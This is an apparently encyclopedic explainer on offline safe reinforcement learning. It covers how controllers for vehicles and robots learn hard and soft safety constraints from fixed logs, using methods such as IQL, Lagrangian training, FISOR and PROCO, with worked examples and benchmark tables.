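# Offline safe reinforcement learning: learning hard constraints from fixed datasets, and why the trade-off is fixed after training

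## Learning a safe controller from logged data

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller on a fixed set of recorded data to perform a task well while avoiding states its designers regard as unsafe. In reinforcement learning, each action receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that measures harm. When training is offline, the algorithm can't learn by trial and error and has to rely on the recorded data. Researchers mostly intend these methods for robots, vehicles, ships and industrial plant.

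Suppose a self-driving car has to reach a destination quickly without hitting a wall, and its controller must be learned without practice drives. The designers have only driving logs, some from human drivers of varying skill and some from an older autopilot. In a few of the logged drives, the car hit the wall.

### The formal frame

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has these parts:

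- A **state** $s$ holds everything about the present moment that matters for what happens next. For the car: position, heading and speed.
- An **action** $a$ is what the controller does in that state, here a steering angle and a setting of throttle or brake.
- The **transition probabilities** $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these chances depend on the current state and action alone, and not on earlier history. The learning algorithm does not know them.
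- The **reward** $r(s,a)$ is the number to maximise, say the distance gained towards the destination in one step.
- The **cost** $c(s)$ is never negative, and it is positive when something unsafe happens. The car gets a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches the wall, and 0 otherwise.
- The **discount factor** $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks what lies further ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

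A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. Running it from a starting state produces a trajectory: the sequence of states and actions, with the rewards and costs along the way. The task is then to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le l,$$

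where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces and $l$ is the cost limit.

The exact formulation varies between papers. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed number of steps and undiscounted sums. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the cost limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, this makes the constraint hard, ruling out even one violation. A positive limit gives a soft constraint, which allows some contact with the wall on average.

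The logs are a list of single steps. Wang and Zhang give each record six entries: the state, the action, the reward, the cost, the next state, and a flag for a true ending. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DSRL, the standard collection of datasets for this problem, which also has a separate flag for time-outs. The distinction matters because a drive that ends in a wreck is evidence of danger, unlike one that ends because the recording ran out.

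The behaviour policy, written $\pi_\beta$, is whatever chose the actions in the logs. For the car, it is a mixture of several people and a machine, and nobody has a formula for it.

### Why the car may not practise

Ordinary reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the controller acts, the algorithm adjusts the policy based on the result, and the adjusted policy is used to collect more data. The early policy is bad, and the algorithm learns which actions are bad by trying them, so the car hits the wall, probably many times.

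Letting a learning algorithm experiment on a real system can be unacceptable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would never accept a half-trained one. Treatment histories, however, already exist. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) studies ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes and restricted zones. A learning algorithm can't experiment there either, but the vessels constantly broadcast their positions, speeds and headings, so data are available. A simulator could replace experiments on the real system, but Brahmanage and Kumar note that a fast and accurate one often takes too much computation for a complex environment.

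Offline training removes the danger from the training phase, so only the finished policy has to be safe (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*). Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning avoids the risks of online exploration but can still be unsafe, because it has no way to verify its guesses about things outside the data.

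The most cautious approach is just to copy the drivers. Behaviour cloning does this by training the policy to predict the logged action from the logged state. It cannot easily do better than the drivers it copies, and small errors add up. If the car drifts a little closer to the wall than any driver did, it has no example to copy, and its next action is likely to be worse. In the worst case given by Levine and colleagues, a policy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step on familiar states makes an expected number of mistakes that can grow like $H^2\epsilon$ over a drive of $H$ steps. If an expert could label the new states the policy reaches, the number would grow only like $H\epsilon$. For $H = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the two terms are 10 and 0.1.

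### Values, and how they go wrong

To improve on the drivers, an algorithm needs some estimate of how good each action is in the long run. Two functions supply it. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ will collect on average from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. $V$ is therefore the average of $Q$ over the actions that $\pi$ would choose. The difference between them is the advantage,

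$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is positive for an action better than the policy's usual choice. If the drivers entering a certain bend average a value of 5, and moderate braking there has a value of 6, moderate braking has an advantage of $+1$. Costs have value functions of their own, with $c$ in place of $r$.

Values are learnable from single steps because they obey a recursion: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, uses this recursion and assumes the best possible action at every later step. It trains a network so that $Q(s,a)$ comes close to the target

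$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The algorithm can therefore join the good first half of one driver's route to the good second half of another's, even though nobody drove the combined route. This is called stitching.

Taking the maximum over actions causes the problem, because the network returns a value for any action, including actions that never appear in the logs. If every driver braked into the bend, the network might value full throttle there at 12, because throttle went together with progress on the straights. Full throttle would actually send the car into the wall. The maximum still selects the 12, and training passes it back, slightly discounted, to the state before the bend and then to earlier states. Even if the network's errors are not optimistic on average, the maximum selects the estimates that are too high.

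A learner that trains online largely corrects this error by acting on it. The car tries full throttle and crashes, and the learner lowers its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this failure extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They observe that optimistic estimates can even help online, because they lead the learner to collect data where its estimates are uncertain. A learner limited to a fixed dataset cannot collect the data it needs to correct them.

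Three experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, tested how badly a standard algorithm called DDPG performs when it learns from logs alone. The first used a dataset from a million steps of a learner with a lot of random noise in its actions, for broad coverage. The second used data from a trained expert. In the third, two learners ran the same algorithm on the same growing pool of data, but only one of them acted in the environment to produce it. The other performed far worse in every trial, despite learning from the same data. On the expert's data, DDPG failed outright. It soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Good data therefore don't prevent the problem, and an expert's logs may be rather poor protection because an expert tries so few actions.

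More data may not help either. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot, HalfCheetah, in which performance rose and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, even though it looks like overfitting.

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, where the network is trained on one distribution of situations and used on another. Levine and colleagues distinguish two forms. A shift in *states*, like the car's drift towards the wall, causes problems when the policy is in use, while a shift in *actions* corrupts training through the maximum above.

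Safety estimates can cause the opposite error to reward estimates. An algorithm that looks for the least dangerous action takes a minimum over all conceivable actions, so it tends to choose one whose danger is badly underestimated. Zheng and colleagues note this risk for their own safety estimates. The same untried action can look like both the fastest and the safest.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a method, IQL, that avoids the maximum and never evaluates the network on an action that is not in the data.

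IQL uses a statistic called the expectile to estimate a value close to that of the best logged action, using only logged actions. A simpler method is to replace the maximum with the value of the action the driver took next. This is stable, but the algorithm then learns the value of average driving, which includes all the bad drivers.

The $\tau$-expectile of a set of numbers $x$ is the value $m$ that minimises the average of

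$$L(x - m), \qquad L(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)|\,u^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 if not. This is the ordinary squared error with lopsided weights. Numbers above $m$ get weight $\tau$, and numbers below it get $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and $m$ is the mean. At $\tau = 0.9$ the numbers above count nine times as much as those below, so $m$ moves up.

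Take the bend again, with four logged actions worth 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5. For the 0.9 expectile, guess that $m$ lies between 6 and 8, and set the upward and downward pulls equal:

$$0.9\,(8 - m) = 0.1\,[(m-2) + (m-4) + (m-6)],$$

which gives $m = 7$.

| Logged action | Value $Q$ | Distance from 7 | Weight | Pull on $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake almost to a stop | 2 | 5 below | 0.1 | 0.5 down |
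| Brake hard | 4 | 3 below | 0.1 | 0.3 down |
| Brake moderately | 6 | 1 below | 0.1 | 0.1 down |
| Brake lightly | 8 | 1 above | 0.9 | 0.9 up |

At $\tau = 0.7$ the answer would be 5.8, and at $\tau = 0.99$ about 7.88. The imaginary value of 12 for full throttle doesn't affect either answer, because no driver used full throttle and the algorithm never evaluates actions missing from the data.

The full method runs as follows.

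1. Fit $V(s)$ to the upper expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over logged actions, with the lopsided loss.
2. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$, with the ordinary squared error. Alternate between these two steps.
3. Extract a policy by weighted behaviour cloning: imitate the logged actions, and give each one a weight of $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$.

With $V = 7$, the advantage of moderate braking falls from $+1$ to $-1$, because it is now compared with something close to the best driver. Light braking has an advantage of $+1$, so with $\beta = 1$ it gets about 7.4 times the weight of moderate braking. With $\beta = 0$, all actions would have equal weight, and step 3 would simply copy the logged actions.

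Keeping $V$ and $Q$ separate prevents IQL from scoring an action by a lucky outcome, which matters a good deal for a controller that is supposed to be safe. Kostrikov and colleagues considered applying the lopsided loss directly to the target in step 2, but rejected this for that reason. Suppose that one driver took the bend much too fast, slid, and happened to come out pointing the right way. An upper expectile over *outcomes* would score that action by its lucky result. In IQL the expectile runs over actions only, and the ordinary squared error in step 2 averages good and bad luck together.

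Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action that the behaviour policy has any chance of taking. In practice, practitioners keep $\tau$ below 1 because fitting gets harder as it rises, and a high expectile depends heavily on the few highest estimates, which may be high by mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and limiting the effect of noise in a finite sample. The example is simplified in another way too. In a continuous problem, the logs rarely contain the same state twice, so the "four actions at the bend" come from four similar moments, and the method depends on the network to treat them as comparable.

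On nine simulated walking and running tasks, whose datasets include many nearly optimal trajectories, IQL scored 692 in total, about the same as the best earlier method's 698. IQL did better on six maze tasks, where few or no logged trajectories are good as a whole and the algorithm has to stitch parts of them together. It scored 378 on these, compared with 304 for the best earlier method and 100 for plain behaviour cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.9$ for the mazes and 0.7 for the walking and running tasks.

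*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) still uses IQL to estimate reward. Zheng and colleagues reversed IQL's loss so that it approximates the lowest logged value, and used it to estimate the worst future violation if the controller acts as safely as it can.

### Three demands on one policy

On its own, IQL knows nothing about the wall. If light braking is worth 8 because it is fast, and it scrapes the wall one time in ten, IQL will still prefer it. Adding safety turns the problem into

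$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[V_r^\pi(s)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[V_c^\pi(s)\right] \le l, \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon,$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the values for reward and cost. $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the designers allow.

Each of these demands can conflict with the others. The fastest line through the bend runs close to the wall, and it may be one that no driver took, in which case the estimate of its value is a guess. Safety can also conflict with staying close to the data. If most of the drivers clipped the wall at this bend, a policy that stays close to them will clip it too, and the safe action may be one that only a single careful driver took.

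Zheng and colleagues consider the three very difficult to balance. They also criticize the common approach, a Lagrangian method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, because it learns the reward values, the cost values and the policy together. Each depends on the others, so a small error in one spreads to the rest and can make training unstable.

This raises the questions of how strictly a method can enforce safety using only logs, and what an operator can still change after training. The method might keep the car off the wall altogether, or only make contact rare. Somebody picks the cost limit, the allowed distance from the data, $\tau$ and $\beta$ before or during training, and an operator who later wants a more cautious or faster car may have only the finished network to work with.

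## Stating the safety requirement: a weight, a budget or a hard limit

Before anyone can train the car, they have to turn "don't hit the wall" into mathematics. The choice matters, because rules that sound alike allow very different driving. Suppose the car has only three possible policies, and each step of contact with the wall costs 1:

| Policy | Average reward per drive | Cost | Average cost per drive |
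|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 in every drive | 0 |
| Scraping | 80 | 10 in every drive | 10 |
| Reckless | 90 | 500 in one drive out of 50, 0 in the rest | 10 |

### What each rule permits

The simplest rule puts a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost and maximises reward $- \lambda \cdot$ cost. The weight sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, so at $\lambda = 2$ the car will touch the wall whenever a step of contact gains more than 2 units of reward. The careful policy scores 60, the scraping one $80 - 10\lambda$ and the reckless one $90 - 10\lambda$, so training produces the reckless policy for any weight below 3 and the careful one for any weight above 3. Designers can't tell from the weight alone which policy they will get, because the result also depends on how much reward the car can gain from contact.

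A soft constraint caps the average total cost instead. With a cost limit of 10, all three policies qualify, and training selects the reckless one because it has the highest reward. That policy spends 500 steps against the wall in one drive out of 50, which averages exactly 10 per drive. It would count as safe under DSRL, with a normalised cost of 1. Discounting loosens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, contact 500 steps into a drive counts for less than a hundredth of the same contact at the start. An average budget may suit gradual damage such as tyre wear, but it suits collisions badly. Zheng and colleagues also class a per-step cost cap above zero as soft, because it still allows some violation.

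A hard constraint uses the violation function $h$ and demands

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Only the careful policy satisfies the hard constraint. For the car, $h$ could be the required clearance minus the distance to the wall. If the required clearance is 0.5 metres, $h$ is $-1.5$ at a distance of 2 metres and $+0.3$ at 0.2 metres. The cost $c = \max(h, 0)$ is then positive only when the car is too close. In some states no policy can satisfy the constraint, for instance when the car is a metre from the wall and heading for it at full speed. A method based on hard constraints needs a separate goal for such states.

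A lexicographic order ranks policies by safety first and uses reward only to break ties. It also picks the careful policy. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first minimises expected cost, then maximises reward among the policies whose expected cost is within a limit. It needs the limit because two policies rarely have exactly the same cost, so reward would otherwise have almost no effect on the choice. But the limit also brings back the soft constraint, and with a limit of 10 the reward stage may choose the reckless policy.

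LexiSafe stayed within the limit on all 12 of its single-cost test tasks, with normalised costs from 0.18 to 0.92. That is good for a soft constraint, but it isn't zero violation. Its theory bounds the expected cost by the limit plus an error term. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of records and grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 40,000 at the discount factor of 0.995 that Yang and colleagues used. The ordering seems more useful when there are several kinds of harm. In a driving simulator, a version trained on crashes, then speeding, then reward brought the crash cost under its limit, then the speeding cost, and only then raised the reward.

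### Letting training find the weight

A fixed weight is easy to use if somebody knows the right one. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried five weights from 0 to 5 on a task where a simulated drone has to fly in a circle and stay inside a permitted zone. With a cost limit of 5, the two lowest weights gave normalised costs of 18.18 and 16.52, and the middle one gave 2.47. The two highest brought the cost to zero, but reward fell from 0.90 at the lowest weight to 0.47 and 0.39. One of the five weights was quite good, but finding out which one normally means running the policies, and an offline learner can't do this.

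Yang and colleagues had less success with a weighted sum on the driving simulator. They kept the weight on speeding at 1 and tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000, but none gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce crashes. The failure probably comes from the data and the estimates, since in principle a large enough weight should make crashes dominate everything else, but this is evidence from only one task.

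Lagrangian training adjusts the weight automatically. For the requirement $V_c \le l$, define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r - \lambda\,(V_c - l), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Hold the policy fixed and suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, $V_c - l$ is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals $V_r$. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ for ever and drive $L$ to minus infinity. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit. Lagrangian methods solve the problem in the opposite order:

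$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi \; \left[ V_r - \lambda\,(V_c - l) \right].$$

The swap gives the same answer if policies can be mixed at random and at least one policy is strictly below the limit. Suppose the limit in the example is 5. Only the careful policy meets it on its own, with a reward of 60. Tossing a coin before each drive to choose between the careful and reckless policies gives an average reward of 75 and an average cost of 5. At $\lambda = 3$, the careful policy scores $60 + 15 = 75$ and the reckless one $90 - 15 = 75$. At any other weight, one of them scores more than 75. The minimum over $\lambda$ of the higher score is therefore 75, the same as the coin toss's average reward.

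An ordinary offline algorithm can do the inner maximisation. Chemingui and colleagues point out that $L$ is simply the value of a modified reward,

$$r - \lambda\,\bigl(c - (1-\gamma)\,l\bigr),$$

because a constant $(1-\gamma)l$ at every step adds up to $l$ after discounting. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 10, the allowance is 0.1 per step. Between policy updates, the algorithm adjusts the weight with a step size $\eta$:

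$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c - l)\bigr).$$

Even with perfect estimates, the weight may not settle. When $\lambda$ is below 3, the best policy is reckless and its cost of 10 exceeds the limit of 5, so the weight rises. When $\lambda$ is above 3, the best policy is careful and its cost is 0, so the weight falls. The average of the policies found during training is the right mixture, but the last policy is either reckless or careful.

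Working offline adds a worse problem, because the learner has to estimate $V_c$ for a policy that nobody has driven. If the true cost is 25, the limit is 10 and the estimate is 6, the update lowers the weight when it should raise it. The policy then takes more risk and moves further from the logged driving, so the next estimate is likely to be worse.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors in cost estimates are more dangerous than errors in reward estimates. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions is still correct and the policy doesn't change. Cost estimates also have to be right in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares them with the limit and can accept an unsafe policy if they are too low.

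### Early methods and their successors

Three early methods still serve as standard comparisons. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline algorithm that stays close to the logged actions. CPQ treats any action unlike those in the logs as unsafe and updates its reward values only on safe state-action pairs. COptiDICE estimates how often a good policy within the cost limit would visit each state and action, then derives the policy from those frequencies.

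Zheng and colleagues tested all three on 26 DSRL tasks, with strict cost limits of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. The table gives the average reward and cost for each group of tasks. A reward of 0 matches the worst logged trajectory, and a reward of 1 matches the best.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (reward / cost) | MetaDrive driving (reward / cost) |
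|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 26 | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 of 26 | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| CPQ | 13 of 26 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 2 of 26 | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |

BCQ-Lag was no safer than copying the logs. CPQ had a better record, but nine of its 13 successes were driving tasks on which it earned less reward than the worst logged drive. These results also vary considerably between papers. On a simulated running task with the same limit of 10, CPQ's normalised cost was 2.56 in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 14.7 in Guo and colleagues'.

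Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, avoids evaluating the cost of each new policy separately. They say that an earlier Lagrangian method needed four such evaluations in every round, so errors could build up over the rounds. O3SRL works as follows:

1. Pick a few candidate weights, such as five values between 0 and 5, and give each the same probability.
2. Draw one of them and use it to compute the modified reward for every logged step.
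3. Train the policy on the modified rewards for ten small updates.
4. Make the weight more likely in future if the estimated value under it was low, then return to step 2.

Step 4 acts as the opponent. While the policy is over the limit, high weights give low values, so the algorithm draws high weights more often. Once the policy is under the limit, a weight of zero gives the lowest value.

With a limit of 5, O3SRL stayed within the limit on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and with a limit of 10 it did so on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the drone task it earned a reward of 0.49, hardly more than the best safe fixed weight. Its advantage was clearer with a looser limit of 40, where it earned 0.65 and the best safe fixed weight earned 0.52. Someone still has to choose the largest weight allowed, and with a maximum of 2 the drone's normalised cost was 13.32. The convergence proof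 covers an average over all the policies in training, but storing them all takes too much memory, so Chemingui and colleagues return only the last one.

DRCORL, the method of Guo and colleagues, switches between goals. It first trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the logged actions, and uses this to keep the final policy close to the data. It then compares the estimated cost with a band around the limit. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 2 on each side, it would improve only reward below 8 and reduce only cost above 12. In between, it averages the two directions of improvement, $g_r$ for reward and $g_c$ for cost. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other:

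$$g_r - (g_r \cdot u)\,u, \qquad \text{where } u = g_c / \|g_c\|,$$

and likewise for $g_c$. Take $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1, 1)$. The corrected directions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both goals. To guard against low cost estimates, DRCORL trains several cost networks and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. On four simulated walking and running tasks its normalised costs ranged from 0 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reaching zero violations offline remains difficult.

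### Tightening the limit, and setting it to zero

Lowering the limit does not always fix a soft constraint that allows too much contact. Zheng and colleagues tried three limits in three environments and found most soft-constraint methods highly sensitive to the choice. In some cases a smaller limit led to a higher final cost. A likely reason is that the limit applies to the estimated cost, so a tighter limit favours actions whose danger the network underestimates.

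This doesn't happen with every method. When Chemingui and colleagues lowered O3SRL's limit from 40 to 20 and then to 5, the actual cost fell each time on all four tasks they tried. But the designer of a real system can't assume that a lower limit will reduce the actual cost, and checking requires running the policy.

Setting the limit to zero gives a hard constraint in theory, but a neural network's estimation errors make the constraint difficult to check. Suppose a policy is perfectly safe, with a true cost value of 0, and the network's estimates are off by about 0.05 in either direction. Roughly half the estimates are then above zero, and the algorithm rejects the policy in those states. Almost no policy passes the check in every state. The Lagrangian argument also no longer holds, because it requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, and no cost is below zero.

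A feasibility value built from $h$ has a margin for error. If the worst value of $h$ that the car will meet is $-1$, an estimate that is off by 0.05 is still negative, so the state still counts as feasible. The cost function loses this margin because it is 0 in every safe state.

Zheng and colleagues tested the difference with their own hard-constraint method, FISOR, by replacing its feasibility value with a cost value. Reward fell on all eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, from 0.73 to $-0.33$ on one of them, because the cost version wrongly classed large regions as infeasible and left the policy little room to pursue reward. The cost version also exceeded the normalised cost limit of 1 on two tasks, reaching 2.16 and 5.12, while the original stayed below the limit on all eight.

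Training a policy to meet a hard constraint doesn't guarantee that it will. When Chemingui and colleagues reran FISOR on the same eight tasks, it exceeded a cost limit of 5 on two of them.

### Building h from recorded cost

Logs rarely contain a distance to the nearest hazard. DSRL supplies only the cost, so Zheng and colleagues construct the violation function from it. Their $h$ is $-1$ in every state without a recorded cost and a positive constant $M$ in every state with one.

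They set $M = 25$ for all 26 tasks because they found that training works best when the average predicted feasibility value is near zero. For example, if one value in 26 is 25 and the rest are $-1$, the average is 0. Designers can check this average during training without running the policy.

This $h$ is much cruder than a distance. It is $-1$ for a car 10 centimetres from the wall and for one 10 metres away, and 25 for both a scrape and a wreck. Any warning of a coming collision therefore has to come from the feasibility value, which takes later states into account.

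$M$ also affects how much risk the method allows. When outcomes are random, fitting by squared error gives roughly their average. If an action leads to a violation with probability $p$ and otherwise stays safe, the average is $pM - (1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $1/(M+1)$. That threshold is about 4% for $M = 25$ and 50% for $M = 1$, so even a "hard" constraint may allow a small chance of violation, depending on $M$.

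### When nobody can write the cost down

All of this assumes that the logs record a cost at each step. For some tasks, people can recognise unsafe behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that trains a policy from short clips of logged behaviour. Each clip is labelled safe or unsafe, and people also compare pairs of clips by how well they perform the task. PreSa needs neither a cost function nor a learned model of one.

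PreSa scores a clip $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy is than a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to take the actions in it:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises the scores of safe clips above the average and pushes those of unsafe clips below it. The two groups have separate weights, so a few unsafe clips can count as much as many safe ones. The comparisons teach the policy to perform the task, and the safety objective enters as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

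Gong and colleagues report that PreSa learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed offline methods that had access to the true reward and cost. But labeling whole clips loses information. If the car drives well for 49 steps and hits the wall on the last, the label applies to all 50, and the learner needs many other clips to identify which action was at fault. PreSa also has no $h$, so it can't check a hard constraint state by state.

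Some datasets have no safety labels, only comparisons between clips by people who want different things. One passenger may prefer a fast drive and another a smooth one, but neither wants to hit a wall. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to recover the rule these people share. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a common penalty of $-K$ for unsafe behaviour. If $K$ is more than twice the largest possible personal reward over a whole clip, everyone prefers any safe clip to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will then rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

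Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task brings back the fixed weight, and the results are again sensitive to its value. The learned reward also reflects the personal goals of whoever supplied the most data. In one experiment, most users wanted a simulated robot to stand still rather than run, and they contributed ten times as much data as the others. The model gave safe clips higher reward, but it also gave extra reward for standing still, which would hurt any new task that requires speed.

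Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. They learn a set of skills from the comparisons, each acceptable to some of the users, and train a higher-level policy to choose among the skills using only the new task's reward. Since every skill should already satisfy the shared rule, the higher-level policy needs no weight on safety. They report much lower safety costs than training on the task reward alone, and task performance comparable to methods given the true safety signal. The approach depends on the users agreeing about safety. If some passengers would accept a scraped door to arrive sooner, the condition on $K$ fails, and the comparisons no longer guarantee that safe clips rank highest.

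## Checking what the dataset can support

Even a well-stated constraint is no use if the logs lack the behaviour needed to satisfy it, so designers have to check for that behaviour before they pick a method.

The logs must contain safe driving that is worth copying. If the bend requires hard braking and no driver ever braked hard, imitation has no example to follow. A value network's estimate of the result of hard braking would also be only a guess, as it was for full throttle.

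The logs must also include some unsafe driving. If nobody crashed, every recorded cost is 0 and the constructed $h$ is $-1$ everywhere, so there are no violations from which to learn the feasibility value. Keswani and colleagues assume that the logs contain both safe and unsafe trajectories, an assumption common to most of these methods.

A lack of recoveries from danger is easier to overlook. Suppose every driver who came within half a metre of the wall went on to hit it because they all reacted late. Turning the wheel as far as it would go might have prevented the crashes, but the logs contain no evidence of this. A method that uses only logged actions will treat a crash as unavoidable in all such states.

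Wang and Zhang state how much coverage their own method needs. Take a set $C$ of safe states, and suppose that in each of them the logged drivers had a probability of at least $p$ of choosing an action that keeps the car in $C$ without a violation. The method estimates this probability and keeps the states where the estimate reaches a threshold. If the estimates can be too low by $\varepsilon_-$ or too high by $\varepsilon_+$, the threshold has to satisfy

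$$\varepsilon_+ < \text{threshold} \le p - \varepsilon_-.$$

They prove that the learned region then includes all of $C$ and, in the limit, no state from which a violation is unavoidable. If 5% of drivers braked hard and the errors are at most 2 percentage points either way, any threshold above 2% and up to 3% works, but no threshold works if only 3% braked hard. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, and in practice nobody knows the size of the errors, so the result is more useful for thinking about rare actions than as a test to run.

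*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a cruder check, which is to plot each trajectory's total reward against its total cost. If the low-cost side of the plot is empty, the dataset contains little safe driving to copy. A cluster of trajectories with high reward and high cost gives a learner an incentive to take risks. Because the plot shows only totals, it can't show whether anyone braked hard at a particular bend.

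DSRL's datasets are probably better spread than most real logs. For each task, DSRL uses data from expert policies trained under a range of cost limits, then thins out the crowded parts of the plot of cost against reward. It also includes filters that make the data worse, for example by deleting trajectories with low cost and high reward, or by relabelling some dangerous trajectories as low-cost and high-reward.

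### Logs with almost no violations

Companies that collect data carefully can end up with no crashes at all. A safety driver takes over whenever the car gets too close to the wall, and the recording stops there. The last recorded state is still safe, but without the driver the car would have crashed a moment later. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations from a written description of the danger:

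1. Train several neural networks on the logs to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the best five.
2. Give a language model a description of the task, the meaning of each number in the state, and the safety rule. It writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the rule.
3. Check the program on up to 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should catch, and on the safe logs, of which it should flag 10–30%. If it fails, report the result to the language model and try again, up to ten times.
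4. Start from logged states, add noise to the policy's actions, and predict one step ahead. Keep only the predictions that the program labels unsafe.
5. Relabel the logs with the program, then learn the feasibility value from the logs and the predicted violations together. Reward values and the policy still come from the logs alone.

In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The language model's first program used exactly that distance and flagged 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. Xue and colleagues accepted the third, which used 0.45 metres. The extra margin matters because prediction errors grow with every step. If the program counts anything within 0.45 metres of a hazard as unsafe, a state that can't avoid a violation is only about a step from a labelled one, so the networks don't have to predict far ahead.

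Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing every unsafe sample from the training data. They added PROCO to FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, which are all offline safe methods. The costs below are divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if the divided cost is 1 or less.

| Method | Safe tasks alone | Reward / cost alone | Safe tasks with PROCO | Reward / cost with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
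| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 17 | 0.36 / 4.44 | – | – |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 0.38 / 6.99 | 8 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 0.38 / 4.96 | 12 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 0.50 / 10.70 | 15 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 |

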